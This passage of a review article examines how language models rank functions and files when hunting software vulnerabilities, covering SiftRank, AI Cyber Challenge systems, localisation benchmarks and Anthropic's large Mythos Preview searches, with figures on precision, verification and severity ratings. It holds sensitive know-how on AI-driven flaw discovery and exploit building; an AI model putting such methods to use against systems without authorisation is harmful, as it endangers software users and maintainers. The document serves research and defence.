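Gross first tried pointwise scores, but the model didn't score functions consistently even with a clear rubric. According to the talk, such scores also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. As an analogy, Gross cites CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, on which more than 200 flaws had already received a 10 that year. Gross doesn't give the distribution of a model's scores.

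One likely cause is that almost any function looks risky with nothing to compare it to. Risse and colleagues could imagine a dangerous context for most "secure" functions, and a model that sees only one function may rate it as risky for the same reason.

Tied scores cause the same problem as yes-or-no flags. If a model gives 5,000 functions a score of 10, an agent with time to check 100 has to choose among them at random, so its expected precision is the same as for all 5,000. A 1-to-5 rating, like the one Anthropic used for files with its model Claude Mythos Preview, can leave even larger ties.

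Token probabilities break most ties because they can take any value between 0 and 1, but a finer scale isn't necessarily more accurate. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, ranking by these probabilities put a vulnerable function and its fixed version in the right order about as often as chance would. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and a probe like Lbath and Amini's needs even more access to the model.

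### What calibration adds

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. About 80% of the functions it scores at 0.8 should be vulnerable. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into ten bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A model that always states 100% confidence but is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.8.

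Calibration and ranking are separate qualities. Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable. A model scores 100 functions at 0.9, of which 9 are vulnerable, and the other 900 at 0.1, of which 1 is vulnerable. The gaps between the score and the actual rate are 0.81 and about 0.10, so the calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, is about 0.17. The top 100 still have a precision of 9%, a lift of 9 over the base rate of 1%. A model that scored every function at 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

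Rescaling the scores afterwards can often fix their calibration, but the standard methods don't reorder the functions. Calibrated scores are still useful for deciding when to stop working down the list, because they estimate the chance that the next function is vulnerable.

Siddiq and colleagues had three models write 36,000 pieces of code, tested the code for vulnerabilities and compared the results with the models' confidence that it was secure. All three models were often overconfident, and their calibration was worse on tasks from larger projects. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old. A model's confidence in code it has just written may also differ from its confidence in existing functions. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for the functions of a whole program.

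### How often the same code gets the same verdict

The same function can also get a different score on another run, even at temperature 0, a setting at which the model should always choose the most probable token. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) attributes the variation at temperature 0 to rounding in the chips' arithmetic and to changes in how providers run the model. It repeated security verdicts on 200 "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Eleven verdicts changed between runs, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. Seven skills were in both groups, so 22 of the 200 (11%) had unstable verdicts.

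*The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same scan ten times on 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, a Python library for handling images. The verdict was the same every time for 93.1% of them. Most of these places are probably easy to dismiss, and a ranking depends on the few that aren't, so this figure probably overstates how stable a ranking would be. Findings supported by several judgments within a run were unanimous across all ten runs 73.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for findings with only one supporting judgment.

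Other tests found more variation. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four Claude models each processed 26 prompts ten times, and on average 81% of the runs for a prompt agreed with its most common verdict. If only two verdicts were possible, coin flips would average 62%. Only about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict in all ten runs. Some of the variation may come from differences in the generated code. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, though Gemini came closest.

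*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) suggests a way to use this instability. Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner, had models scan the same JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings that matched its own scanner's, 134 appeared in all five scans, compared with only 22 of the 161 other findings. Keeping only the findings that appeared every time would raise the share that match from about 50% to 86%. The number of scans in which a finding appears could also serve as a score. But a match with a commercial scanner doesn't prove that a flaw is real, and such scanners may mostly catch obvious flaws.

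Averaging over several runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias. A ranking can be identical on every run and still be inaccurate, as it could be if functions were simply sorted by length.

### SiftRank, step by step

Gross's method, SiftRank, combines batches with repetition. It is the formal version of Raink, an earlier tool by Gross, and it needs no training. The user supplies a list of items and a query that describes what to look for. SiftRank then works as follows:

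1. Shuffle the list.
2. Split it into batches, typically of 10. Any items left over go into a batch in the next trial.
3. Have the model order each batch from most to least relevant, and record each item's position.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new shuffles, and average each item's positions over all the trials so far.
5. Sort the items by average position and find the bend in the curve, where the averages start to rise sharply. Stop when the bend has stayed in the same place for five trials in a row, or after 50 trials.
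6. Fix the order of everything below the bend, and start again at step 1 with only the items above it. Continue until one item remains or the order stops changing.

Here is an invented example with nine functions, A to I, and batches of three. A and B copy data from the network without checking its length, and the others do nothing risky. Each cell shows the order that the model gives:

| Trial | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
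|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, F | B, D, G | E, H, I |
| 2 | A, B, H | I, G, C | F, D, E |
| 3 | A, I, D | B, C, E | H, G, F |

E comes first in the first trial only because its batch has no risky function, and it comes last in the next two. B comes second in the second trial because it shares a batch with A. Averaging evens out this luck. A's average position is 1.00 and B's is 1.33, followed by H and I at 2.00 and the other five at 2.33. The largest jump comes after B, so A and B go on to the next round. A real run would need more trials to check that the largest jump stays there.

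In a small example, Gross ranked 536 internet domain endings, such as .com, by how closely they relate to theoretical mathematics. After five trials with batches of 10, the bend was at an average position of about 3.6, and about 44 endings went on to the next round. After six rounds, .phd, .science and .degree were at the top. The ranking took 12 seconds and cost $0.04 with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model.

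Gross says the cost grows in proportion to the length of the list, which holds as long as each cut removes a large share of the items. Cutting is risky, however, because an item that falls below the bend can't return to the top.

### Finding one repaired function among 2,197

The main demonstration used a security update from the firewall maker SonicWall. The update fixed CVE-2024-53704, a vulnerability the company disclosed in January 2025 that let attackers bypass authentication. SonicWall's advisory mentioned session cookies but didn't identify the faulty function. The update changed 2,197 functions, and the compiled firmware no longer contained their names.

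Gross had GPT-5 nano summarize each function in about four sentences, then added pairs in which one function calls another, for a total of 2,713 items. SiftRank ordered these in batches of five by their relevance to the advisory. The first cut left 254 items. Gross then formed 119 overlapping clusters of functions that call each other and scored the clusters. The top cluster had five functions, including the faulty one. The ranking took 99 seconds and cost $0.82. The whole process, including the summaries and clustering, took about three minutes and cost $1.47.

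The faulty function wasn't the highest-ranked in its cluster. Gross weights each function by the number of rounds it survived divided by its best rank. The two leading functions each have a weight of 5/1 = 5, and the faulty one has 4/4 = 1, slightly less than the weight of what appears to be a logging function. By these weights, it would have been fifth of the 2,197 changed functions, still far better than the average of around 1,100th in a random order.

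It's unclear how much of this success came from comparing functions in batches. SiftRank made 7,622 calls with five functions each, so the model read each function about 14 times on average. Scoring each function separately 14 times and averaging the scores would have taken a similar amount of reading, but Gross doesn't report that comparison.

The demonstration is also only one case, and a much easier one than searching for unknown flaws. The advisory described the kind of function to look for, and the list contained only functions that the update had changed. A summary can easily mention cookies and authentication, but it might leave out a missing length check. The result is good evidence that a cheap model can match functions to a description, but little evidence of whether it can find flaws that nobody has described. Gross reports finding unknown flaws in widely used commercial products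 by asking questions such as which function most likely contains an authentication bypass, but gives no counts or success rate.

In the talk, Gross also used Raink to rank about 2,700 software projects and about 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel by how promising they were as targets. The results looked sensible, but they aren't an independent test, because Gross adjusts the prompt when the results don't match expectations.

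SiftRank's ranking is also only relative. A program with no vulnerabilities would still have a function in first place, so the deep analysis has to determine whether the top-ranked functions are vulnerable.

### What the AI Cyber Challenge finalists measured

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours in 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven and found that five looked for suspicious places and filtered them before going further. Two of the five, Shellphish and Lacrosse, ranked candidates by weighted votes from several tools and models.

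The third-placed team, Theori (2025), used token probabilities to rank bug reports. Its system asked a model to label each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and turned the probabilities of those two words into a score between 0 and 1. It drew several samples per report because the probabilities varied. Scoring cost about $0.001 per report and a full investigation by an agent cost about $0.50, so only the top 20% went to the agent. For 10,000 reports, that is $10 for scoring and $1,000 for the agent, compared with $5,000 for investigating them all. Theori doesn't report how many of the real flaws were in the top 20%, so it is unclear whether the saving justified any real flaws it missed. The reports came from bug-finding tools and models, so the system ranked suspected flaws, not all functions.

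The system described in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* scored functions directly. When it had no input that triggered a flaw, it had a model give a score from 1 to 10 to every function that a fuzzer could reach. For C code, 10 meant that a memory error was certain, and 7 to 9 meant that there were strong signs of one. The system kept functions that scored at least 7 and by default passed the top five to the model that wrote the repair. The paper gives no figure for how often the right function was among them.

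Team Atlanta, the winning team, had one agent choose promising functions that handle untrusted input and another flag dangerous operations. The team's *MLLA* credits the component that includes these agents with finding at least seven vulnerabilities. The team couldn't measure the component's exact contribution because it had turned off logging to save money.

The contest scores don't fill this gap, because a team with a good ranking method could easily have lost to one with more stable software. Zhang and colleagues found that technical stability explained most of the difference between teams, and several systems stopped working partway through.

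The closest thing to a measured benefit comes from *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), in which Sheng, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the contest's fourth-placed system and tested it on 40 of the contest's vulnerabilities. For each fuzzer, a model first divides the program into at most five features, such as reading one part of an image file, and names each feature's core functions. The system analyses those functions first. It takes them one at a time because the team found that models given several functions at once tend to overlook some of them. SiftRank's batches could have the same problem, although ordering functions takes less attention to detail than finding their flaws.

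Removing this step cut the number of vulnerabilities found in the 40 tests from 36 to 29. Only the 20 tests that searched a whole program used the step. If the other 20 results stayed the same, finds in the whole-program searches fell from 18 to 11. The average time per successful find in those searches rose from 18 to 48 minutes. The total number of finds fell by a similar amount without the agent that checks suspected flaws (to 30) or without the tools that observe the running program (to 28).

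The effect is large, but the test removed both the grouping by feature and the priority order, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of ranking. Sheng and colleagues also gave the system the right fuzzer for each vulnerability, so the search was already limited to code that the fuzzer could reach.

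## Whole-repository tests against known vulnerabilities

The most direct way to test a ranking is to take a project as it was just before its developers fixed a known flaw, rank its functions and check how high the function they fixed comes. In the few studies that do something like this, many flaws are missed before the ranking, when a lightweight filter decides which functions to rank, or after it, when an agent stops reading too soon, so the ranking step often isn't the main obstacle.

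### Losses before the ranking step

*Look Here, Then Decide* describes a system that searches C and C++ projects for memory errors. Two kinds of simple program pick the candidates. One searches a project's change history for fixes that added a safety check, then looks for similar code that still lacks it. The other looks for risky patterns in the current code, such as copying data into a fixed-size buffer when the input determines the length. The small language model Intern-Decision-4B then scores each candidate. It receives the function's code and answers two fixed questions: whether the code handles data from an untrusted source, and whether it has the kind of flaw the pattern suggests.

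For the test, the researchers drew 75 CVEs at random from the National Vulnerability Database, all of them memory errors published between January 2023 and September 2026 whose fixes changed no more than three functions. The system received each project as it was just before the fix, with no information about the flaw. This is where the flaws were lost:

| Stage | CVEs remaining | Lost at this stage |
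|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in the test | 75 | |
| Fixed function present in the extracted code | 72 | 3 |
| Flagged as a candidate | 29 | 43 |
| Within the limit on candidates per project, so scored by the model | 18 | 11 |
| Among the project's 25 highest scores | 16 | 2 |

Of the 59 flaws that didn't reach the top 25, 57 had dropped out before the ranking, so even a perfect ranking would have added only two. The filters mainly target writes outside a buffer and flagged 18 of the 41 such flaws. They also flagged 7 of 19 reads outside a buffer and 2 of 8 uses of memory the program had already released.

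The ranking itself did somewhat better than chance:

| Order of the candidates | Top 10 | Top 25 | Top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Random, expected number | 7.0 | 11.1 | 13.4 |

The difference in the top 10 could easily be luck. The counts are also slightly inflated, because the system splits long functions into parts and treats a high score for any part as a hit. Counting only the part that contains the fix lowers the totals to 8, 11 and 12, though the random figures would presumably fall too.

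Random order does so well here because the lists are short. In a whole project with 2,000 functions, 25 random picks would include the fixed function only 1.25% of the time, or in about one of 75 cases. So the filters that lose most of the flaws probably also provide most of the system's advantage over random choice. Precision was still low, at least as measured by known flaws. The 75 lists held up to 25 functions each, or up to 1,875 in total, and 16 hits is about 1% of that.

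### Precision in the search for new flaws

The same researchers ran their system on more than 4,000 projects and confirmed 187 new memory errors, all reproducible as crashes. They give several measures of precision for this search and warn that these can't be combined into one figure, because each has a different denominator.

In early trials, 3 to 7% of randomly chosen candidates looked worth pursuing on a first review, compared with 24 to 43% of those at the top of the ranked lists. The ranked lists had also gone through extra filters, so this comparison overstates how much the model's ranking helped. The 43% figure comes from a list that included the project the researchers had used to check their pattern. Without that project, 4 of 24 candidates (17%) looked worth pursuing, and many such candidates turn out not to be flaws.

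Confirmed flaws are a stricter measure. Across 51 lists that each contained at least one, the model ranked 24 confirmed flaws in the top ten in total. Random order would have put 3.2 there, and sorting by the number of risky places in each function put 6. About 5% of the model's 510 top-ten positions held a confirmed flaw.

The lift over random order was 7.5, but the researchers call this an upper bound because reviewers had read down from the top of these same lists and were less likely to confirm flaws near the bottom. Rejected candidates ranked slightly higher on average than confirmed flaws, so the scores did little to distinguish real flaws from false leads among the functions that people read.

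The researchers also estimated precision for a pool in which 1 in 200 candidates is real. The model reached 9.2% in the top 25, about 18 times the base rate, and a model six times as large reached 6.2%. These labels have the same bias, because the smaller model's scores determined which candidates people read. In one trial that used the scores as a filter, a threshold of 0.5 discarded all three real leads.

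### Antaeus: choosing functions by their names and calls

Memory errors often leave a visible pattern, such as an unchecked copy, but logic flaws may not. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One libvirt function sets how long to wait for a reply. Every line of it is correct, but it lacks the check that similar functions use to reject read-only users. A read-only user can therefore set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service.

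Their system, Antaeus, looks for failures of access control and leaks of sensitive information in C and C++ projects. It chooses functions as follows:

1. A keyword search discards code that is unlikely to involve permissions, configuration or other sensitive operations.
2. The system reduces each remaining function to its name, its inputs and outputs, and the names of the functions it calls. This lets a language model consider far more functions at once than it could if it read their full code.
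3. An AI agent reads these summaries in batches and ranks the functions by their relevance to one class of flaw.
4. The system analyses every function the agent selected, adding the code of the functions it calls and a description of the whole project.

The test used 35 projects with one known flaw each. Antaeus was not given the class of each flaw, so it made one pass for each of the two classes. Over both passes, the keyword search left 186,859 functions, and the agent cut these to 6,112, or about 175 per project. The 6,112 included all 35 vulnerable functions.

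Armillotta and colleagues don't compare this with random choice, but their counts for each project allow the calculation. Selecting the same number of functions at random from those left by the keyword search would have kept about 5.5 of the 35. The agent kept all seven of the flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, while random choice would have kept about one.

This is good evidence that a language model can choose functions well from little more than names and calls, but weaker evidence that it can rank them precisely. Only 1 in 175 selected functions was the known vulnerable one, and the study reports no positions within the selection. The researchers also refined their prompts during development, which may have tuned the system to projects like these.

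### What agents did with the ranking

A report counted as finding a flaw only if it identified the right function and explained what was wrong. Antaeus found 20 of the 35 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4. The best alternative, an Opus 4.7 agent that received Antaeus's ranking, found 13.

These totals count a flaw as found if a system reported it in any of three runs. The table also gives the average number found per run, calculated from the results for each project. The last column divides that average by the total number of reports in a run.

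| System | Found in any run | Found per run | False reports per run | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.7 on each selected function alone | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 | 0.4% |
| Opus 4.7 agent, exploring freely | 5 | 2.3 | 410 | 0.6% |
| Opus 4.7 agent with the ranking | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 | 0.6% |
| Opus 4.8 agent, exploring freely | 7 | 4.0 | 240 | 1.6% |
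| Opus 4.8 agent with the ranking | 9 | 3.7 | 598 | 0.6% |

With the ranking, the Opus 4.7 agent found nearly three times as many vulnerabilities per run, and false reports rose by about the same factor. Part of the gain may be accidental, because one of the free agent's three runs appears to have failed entirely. On each of the 28 older projects, at least one of those runs produced no false reports. Excluding the failed run would raise the free agent's average to about three finds.

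With the ranking, the newer Opus 4.8 found slightly fewer flaws per run than without it and made more than twice as many false reports. An agent running GPT-5.4 found none of the flaws, with or without the ranking.

According to Armillotta and colleagues, the agents still inspected only some of the functions on the list, whereas Antaeus inspected all of them. But checking every function wasn't enough either. Opus 4.7 found only 9 flaws when it judged each selected function in isolation, and Antaeus found 11 without a description of the project. Adding context did little for REVA and made some other models worse, but context probably matters more for logic flaws, because the rules about who may do what differ from project to project.

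### Audit priorities from past root causes

A ranking can also draw on where earlier flaws occurred. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting*, Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write explanations of what caused past flaws in 30 programs. The researchers used about 170 of these explanations to derive a scoring rule that doesn't require a language model.

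A function gets points for the role of its file (such as a parser, which interprets input files), its own role and the kind of data it handles. It gets two more points if this combination is among the 15 most common in past flaws. Each of these patterns in its code adds another three:

- A loop moves through a buffer by advancing a position itself, with no check of the buffer's size in the loop's condition.
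- A setup routine copies values from an input file's header into variables that the program later uses as lengths, counts or positions.

The researchers tested the rule on 108 other CVEs from 19 projects. At least 42 of these came from projects whose other flaws the researchers had used to derive the rule, which may have given it an advantage. Functions with at least 10 points made up 22% of each project on average and included 63% of the functions that the fixes changed. Selecting the same number of functions by cyclomatic complexity captured 31%, by the number of alarms from three bug-finding tools about 22%, and at random about 21%. Using the two code patterns alone captured 61%, so the roles added little.

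A lift of about 3 is useful, but the study didn't compare it with sorting functions by length. In Du and colleagues' projects, the longest 20% of functions contained 64% of the vulnerable ones, which is also a lift of about 3. Length might have done poorly in this study, because the projects differ and complexity, which usually rises with length, did poorly. The rule also scored the code after the fix had added the missing check to some functions. The 108 CVEs came from only 51 fixes, so the results aren't all independent.

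### The gain with limited reading, and where it vanished

Kawakoya and colleagues then gave the scoring rule to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, along with a list of 13 patterns that had caused past flaws. The agent had to search a whole project without any hint about the known flaw. Its reading was limited, because its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) held 200,000 tokens. With or without the guidance, agents typically opened 12 to 17 files, however large the project was. The table shows how many known flaws had at least one report in the function that the fix changed:

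| Source files in the project | Known flaws | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 83 | 14 | 26 |
| More than 5,000 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| All projects | 108 | 22 | 35 |

Much of the improvement depends on counting reports of closely related problems. Three language models judged whether each report was about the known flaw. The average rose from 15.7 to 21.3 flaws when reports on the same or a closely related problem counted, but only from 11.7 to 13.3 when the root cause had to be the same. Each configuration ran only once per project version, so even the direction of the smaller difference is uncertain.

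The largest project was binutils, a collection of tools for working with compiled programs. The guided agent typically opened 0.1% of its source files. When the researchers tried to explain the failure, they found that the agent tended to stop once it had an example for each pattern that seemed relevant, despite an instruction to continue until it had found everything. In one case it read a binutils file as far as line 7,999, but the vulnerable function began at line 9,287.

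The location scores worked better without the pattern list. In a separate test with Opus 4.7, using the scores alone raised the number of binutils flaws for which the agent filed a report in the right file from 3 to 9 of 15. Better ordering probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the agent also seems to have read more. On one version of LibTIFF, the agent with only the scores opened 67 files, while the agent with both aids opened 40. A report in the right file may also be far from the flaw, since a file can have thousands of lines.

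### Precision for files, and the same projects after the fix

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* directly measures precision and recall for files. It contains 500 known flaws from 290 projects in several programming languages. The model receives a general description of the weakness, such as "path traversal", which makes the task easier than searching without one. It may run up to 15 commands to search and read the code, then lists the files it predicts contain the flaw. The benchmark compares this list with the files that the fix changed.

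The benchmark also gives the model the project after the fix, with the same instructions. Here the model should name no files. The last column shows how often it named at least one anyway:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Named a file after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 31% | 22% | 72% |
| Antares-3B | 30% | 22% | 97% |
| Antares-1B | 27% | 22% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 19% | 42% |
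| GPT-5 Nano | 4% | 2% | 13% |

In *Antares*, the same team at Cisco (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) trained the Antares models to search projects for a described weakness and rewarded them for naming the right files. Antares-3B nearly matched GPT-5.5 at finding vulnerable files, although it has only 3 billion parameters. It also named a file in almost every project whose flaw had been fixed, perhaps because its rewards came from projects that contained a flaw.

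A precision of 30% is probably far above that of random choice, though the benchmark gives no figure for the latter. If 3 of a project's 300 files were vulnerable, random choice would have a precision of 1%. Recall was much less impressive, and for 38% of the flaws none of the 27 models named a correct file.

As in the paired tests, models often flag code after the flaw is gone. Antares-3B names a file whether or not the known flaw is still there, so its answer is almost no evidence that the project has a flaw. This matters little to an agent that only needs a starting point.

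### Memorised flaws and unrecognized finds

A model may have read about a known flaw during training, including which function the developers fixed. Kawakoya and colleagues say their test set probably overlaps with their models' training data. Comparing agents with and without guidance on the same flaws only partly solves this, because guidance might lead an agent to a file where it recognizes a flaw from its training data. Their scoring rule, which uses no language model, doesn't have this problem.

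With Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 16 of the 28 older flaws and 4 of the 7 that became public after the model's training data ended, or 57% of each group. The equal rates are reassuring, but seven flaws are too few to rule out a moderate effect from any exposure to the older flaws in training. In the Cisco benchmark, only 21 of the 500 flaws date from 2026.

Undiscovered flaws distort these tests too. If a model ranks a real but unreported flaw first, the known flaw moves down a place. A fixed project in the Cisco benchmark may still contain another flaw of the same kind, so a model that names a file there could be correct.

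Antaeus's precision could be much higher than measured. Armillotta and colleagues counted every report that didn't explain the known flaw as false, without checking whether it described another real flaw. By that count, about 1% of Antaeus's reports were correct. If 5% of the 1,732 reports counted as false described real flaws, its precision would be about 6%.

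## What large search campaigns reveal about choosing where to look

Searches for unknown flaws are a useful check on tests that use old ones, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. AI companies ran several very large searches in 2026. The companies chose the projects and usually also chose which findings people would check, so these searches weren't controlled experiments. The number of flaws found also depends on the whole system, not just on how it decides where to look.

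### How Anthropic searched with Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched for flaws with a model it announced in April 2026. The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Claude rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that interprets raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5.
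2. Agents start on the highest-rated files and work down the list. Each agent focuses on a different file, partly so that hundreds of them don't find the same bug. It has the source code, a copy of the program that it can run and a short instruction to find a vulnerability.
3. The agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test the guess. It then reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an attack that demonstrates it and steps to reproduce it.
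4. A final agent judges whether each reported bug is real and interesting. This removes bugs that are technically valid but affect almost nobody.

Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. The code failed to check the start of a range of numbers sent by the other computer. This omission is normally harmless, but a start about two billion away from the expected value made two contradictory comparisons both true, and the system then wrote to an invalid address. A quick rating could mark this file as risky because it handles network data, but finding the flaw took much deeper analysis.

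The OpenBSD runs also produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 50, and each came from a separate run, then 1 run in 20 found something, at about $400 per finding. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs of FFmpeg, which people had already fuzzed heavily. These runs found several important flaws, one of them 16 years old.

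### AddressSanitizer as a verifier

Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects them while a program runs. Before the program reads or writes memory, the tool checks a map of which bytes the program may use. It also puts forbidden padding around blocks of memory and marks released blocks as forbidden. If the program touches a forbidden byte, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the line responsible. In the earlier get_entry example, a request for entry 12 of a 10-entry table would read from the padding, so the tool would stop the program.

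AddressSanitizer raises an alarm only when an input causes a real memory error, so a wrong theory about a function isn't enough to trigger it. Carlini and colleagues therefore say the tool perfectly separates real bugs from invented ones. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic found with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reported were real, and the FFmpeg search produced no false positives either. With 112 correct reports, the long-run error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is very low for a bug finder.

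AddressSanitizer checks only code that runs, so it misses a flaw if the agent can't construct an input that reaches it. It can also miss a read that goes far beyond the padding and lands in another valid block of memory. A real memory error isn't necessarily a vulnerability, because an attacker may have no way to supply the input that triggers it.

A working attack is stronger evidence. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that let data from the network overflow a block of memory. Someone reading the source code might have dismissed it, because compilers often add a guard value that blocks such attacks. The model built a working attack, which showed that this function had no guard value.

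### Reliable reports from a poor choice of files

Carlini and colleagues also ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash in each run on a five-tier scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest tiers, a handful in the next two and ten in the most severe, so more than 90% of its runs ended without a crash.

Mythos Preview did more than twice as well as Opus 4.6, which produced about 250 to 275 crashes. Both models started from the same entry points, so a better choice of starting points can't explain the difference. Mythos Preview was probably better at deep analysis, although each model could still decide which code to read from there.

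An invented example shows how reports can be reliable when most of the inspected files are clean. A program has 1,000 files, 50 of which contain one flaw each, and an agent can inspect 100 files. It finds 60% of the flaws in the files it opens, but it also suspects a flaw in 40% of the clean ones. A verifier then confirms every real flaw and wrongly confirms 1% of the false suspicions. These are the expected results for files chosen at random and for files chosen with a ranking that has a lift of 5:

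| | Random choice | Good ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed files among the 100 inspected | 5 | 25 |
| Real flaws found | 3 | 15 |
| False suspicions | 38 | 30 |
| Precision before verification | 7% | 33% |
| Precision of the final reports | 89% | 98% |
| Files inspected per real flaw found | 33 | 7 |

The good ranking finds five times as many flaws, but the precision of the final reports rises only from 89% to 98%. If the verifier never confirmed a false suspicion, that precision would be 100% in both columns. It depends mostly on the verifier, so it is a poor measure of how well the files were chosen. The precision of the first ranking determines how many inspections are wasted.

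### How many findings people confirmed

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate on its disclosure dashboard as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has triaged it. The 94.2% that outside firms had confirmed by November 2026 includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that the project's maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

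The firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. Depending on how many of those were real, the share of real vulnerabilities in the full set could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. It is probably well above 16%, but the reviewed candidates weren't a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) relays the same concern from Echo, a software supply chain company, about figures from May, when the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed.

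Precision rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while the share of candidates the firms had reviewed grew from 8% to 17%. If they had simply started with the best candidates, precision should have fallen as they reviewed more. The rise is mildly reassuring, though better models could have caused it by adding better candidates.

The counts are hard for outsiders to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complains that something about the data looks "fishy" and that Anthropic is withholding the details needed to judge it. Anthropic says it withholds them because most of the flaws don't have a fix yet. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that people can later verify that it hasn't changed the details. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings.

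Anthropic's newer service, OSS Scanner, sends reports to maintainers who opt in, without human review. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, describes a check of 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version. Penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems, judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid.

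One project that signed up was radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Its maintainer, pancake, received 372 reports and spotted no false positives (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). The reports came with nearly everything needed to check them, including inputs that reproduced the problems and AddressSanitizer logs. The proposed fixes were less reliable. They often treated a symptom and left the cause, or missed similar bugs nearby.

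These are the results side by side:

| Search | What people checked | Confirmed as real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, with Opus 4.6 | 112 reports | 112 | 100% |
| Anthropic's open-source search, to May | 1,900 of 23,019 candidates | 1,726 | 90.8% |
| Anthropic's open-source search, to November | 6,376 of 37,966 candidates | 6,009 | 94.2% |
| OSS Scanner, early version | 97 high or critical findings | 96 | 99% |
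| radare2 | 372 reports | 372, by the maintainer's account | 100% |

None of these denominators includes the files in which agents found nothing, so none of the shares is the precision of a ranking.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the findings by hand, spending an average of about two days on each project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws.

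If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the raw findings became reports. This percentage doesn't measure the precision of the raw findings, because the companies removed duplicates as well as errors. If the companies had sent the raw findings, the maintainers would have had to sort them. The maintainers of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take them 30 minutes to an hour.

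### Severity ratings are less reliable

A model can greatly overrate the severity of a real finding. In April, however, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude for 89% of 198 reports and were within one level for 98%.

Later checks were less favourable. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that reviewers checked 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were both real and that severe.

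Echo compared Mythos Preview's severity ratings with independent scores and maintainers' assessments for 27 flaws that had CVE numbers. The model rated eight of them critical, but the other assessments supported only one of those ratings. Overall, it rated 13 flaws too high and one too low. This is a small sample, and flaws with public records may not be typical.

One of the overstated flaws was in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks for other programs. The model rated it critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers scored its severity 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. Severity often depends on how people deploy a program and what access an attacker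 already has, which is hard to tell from source code.

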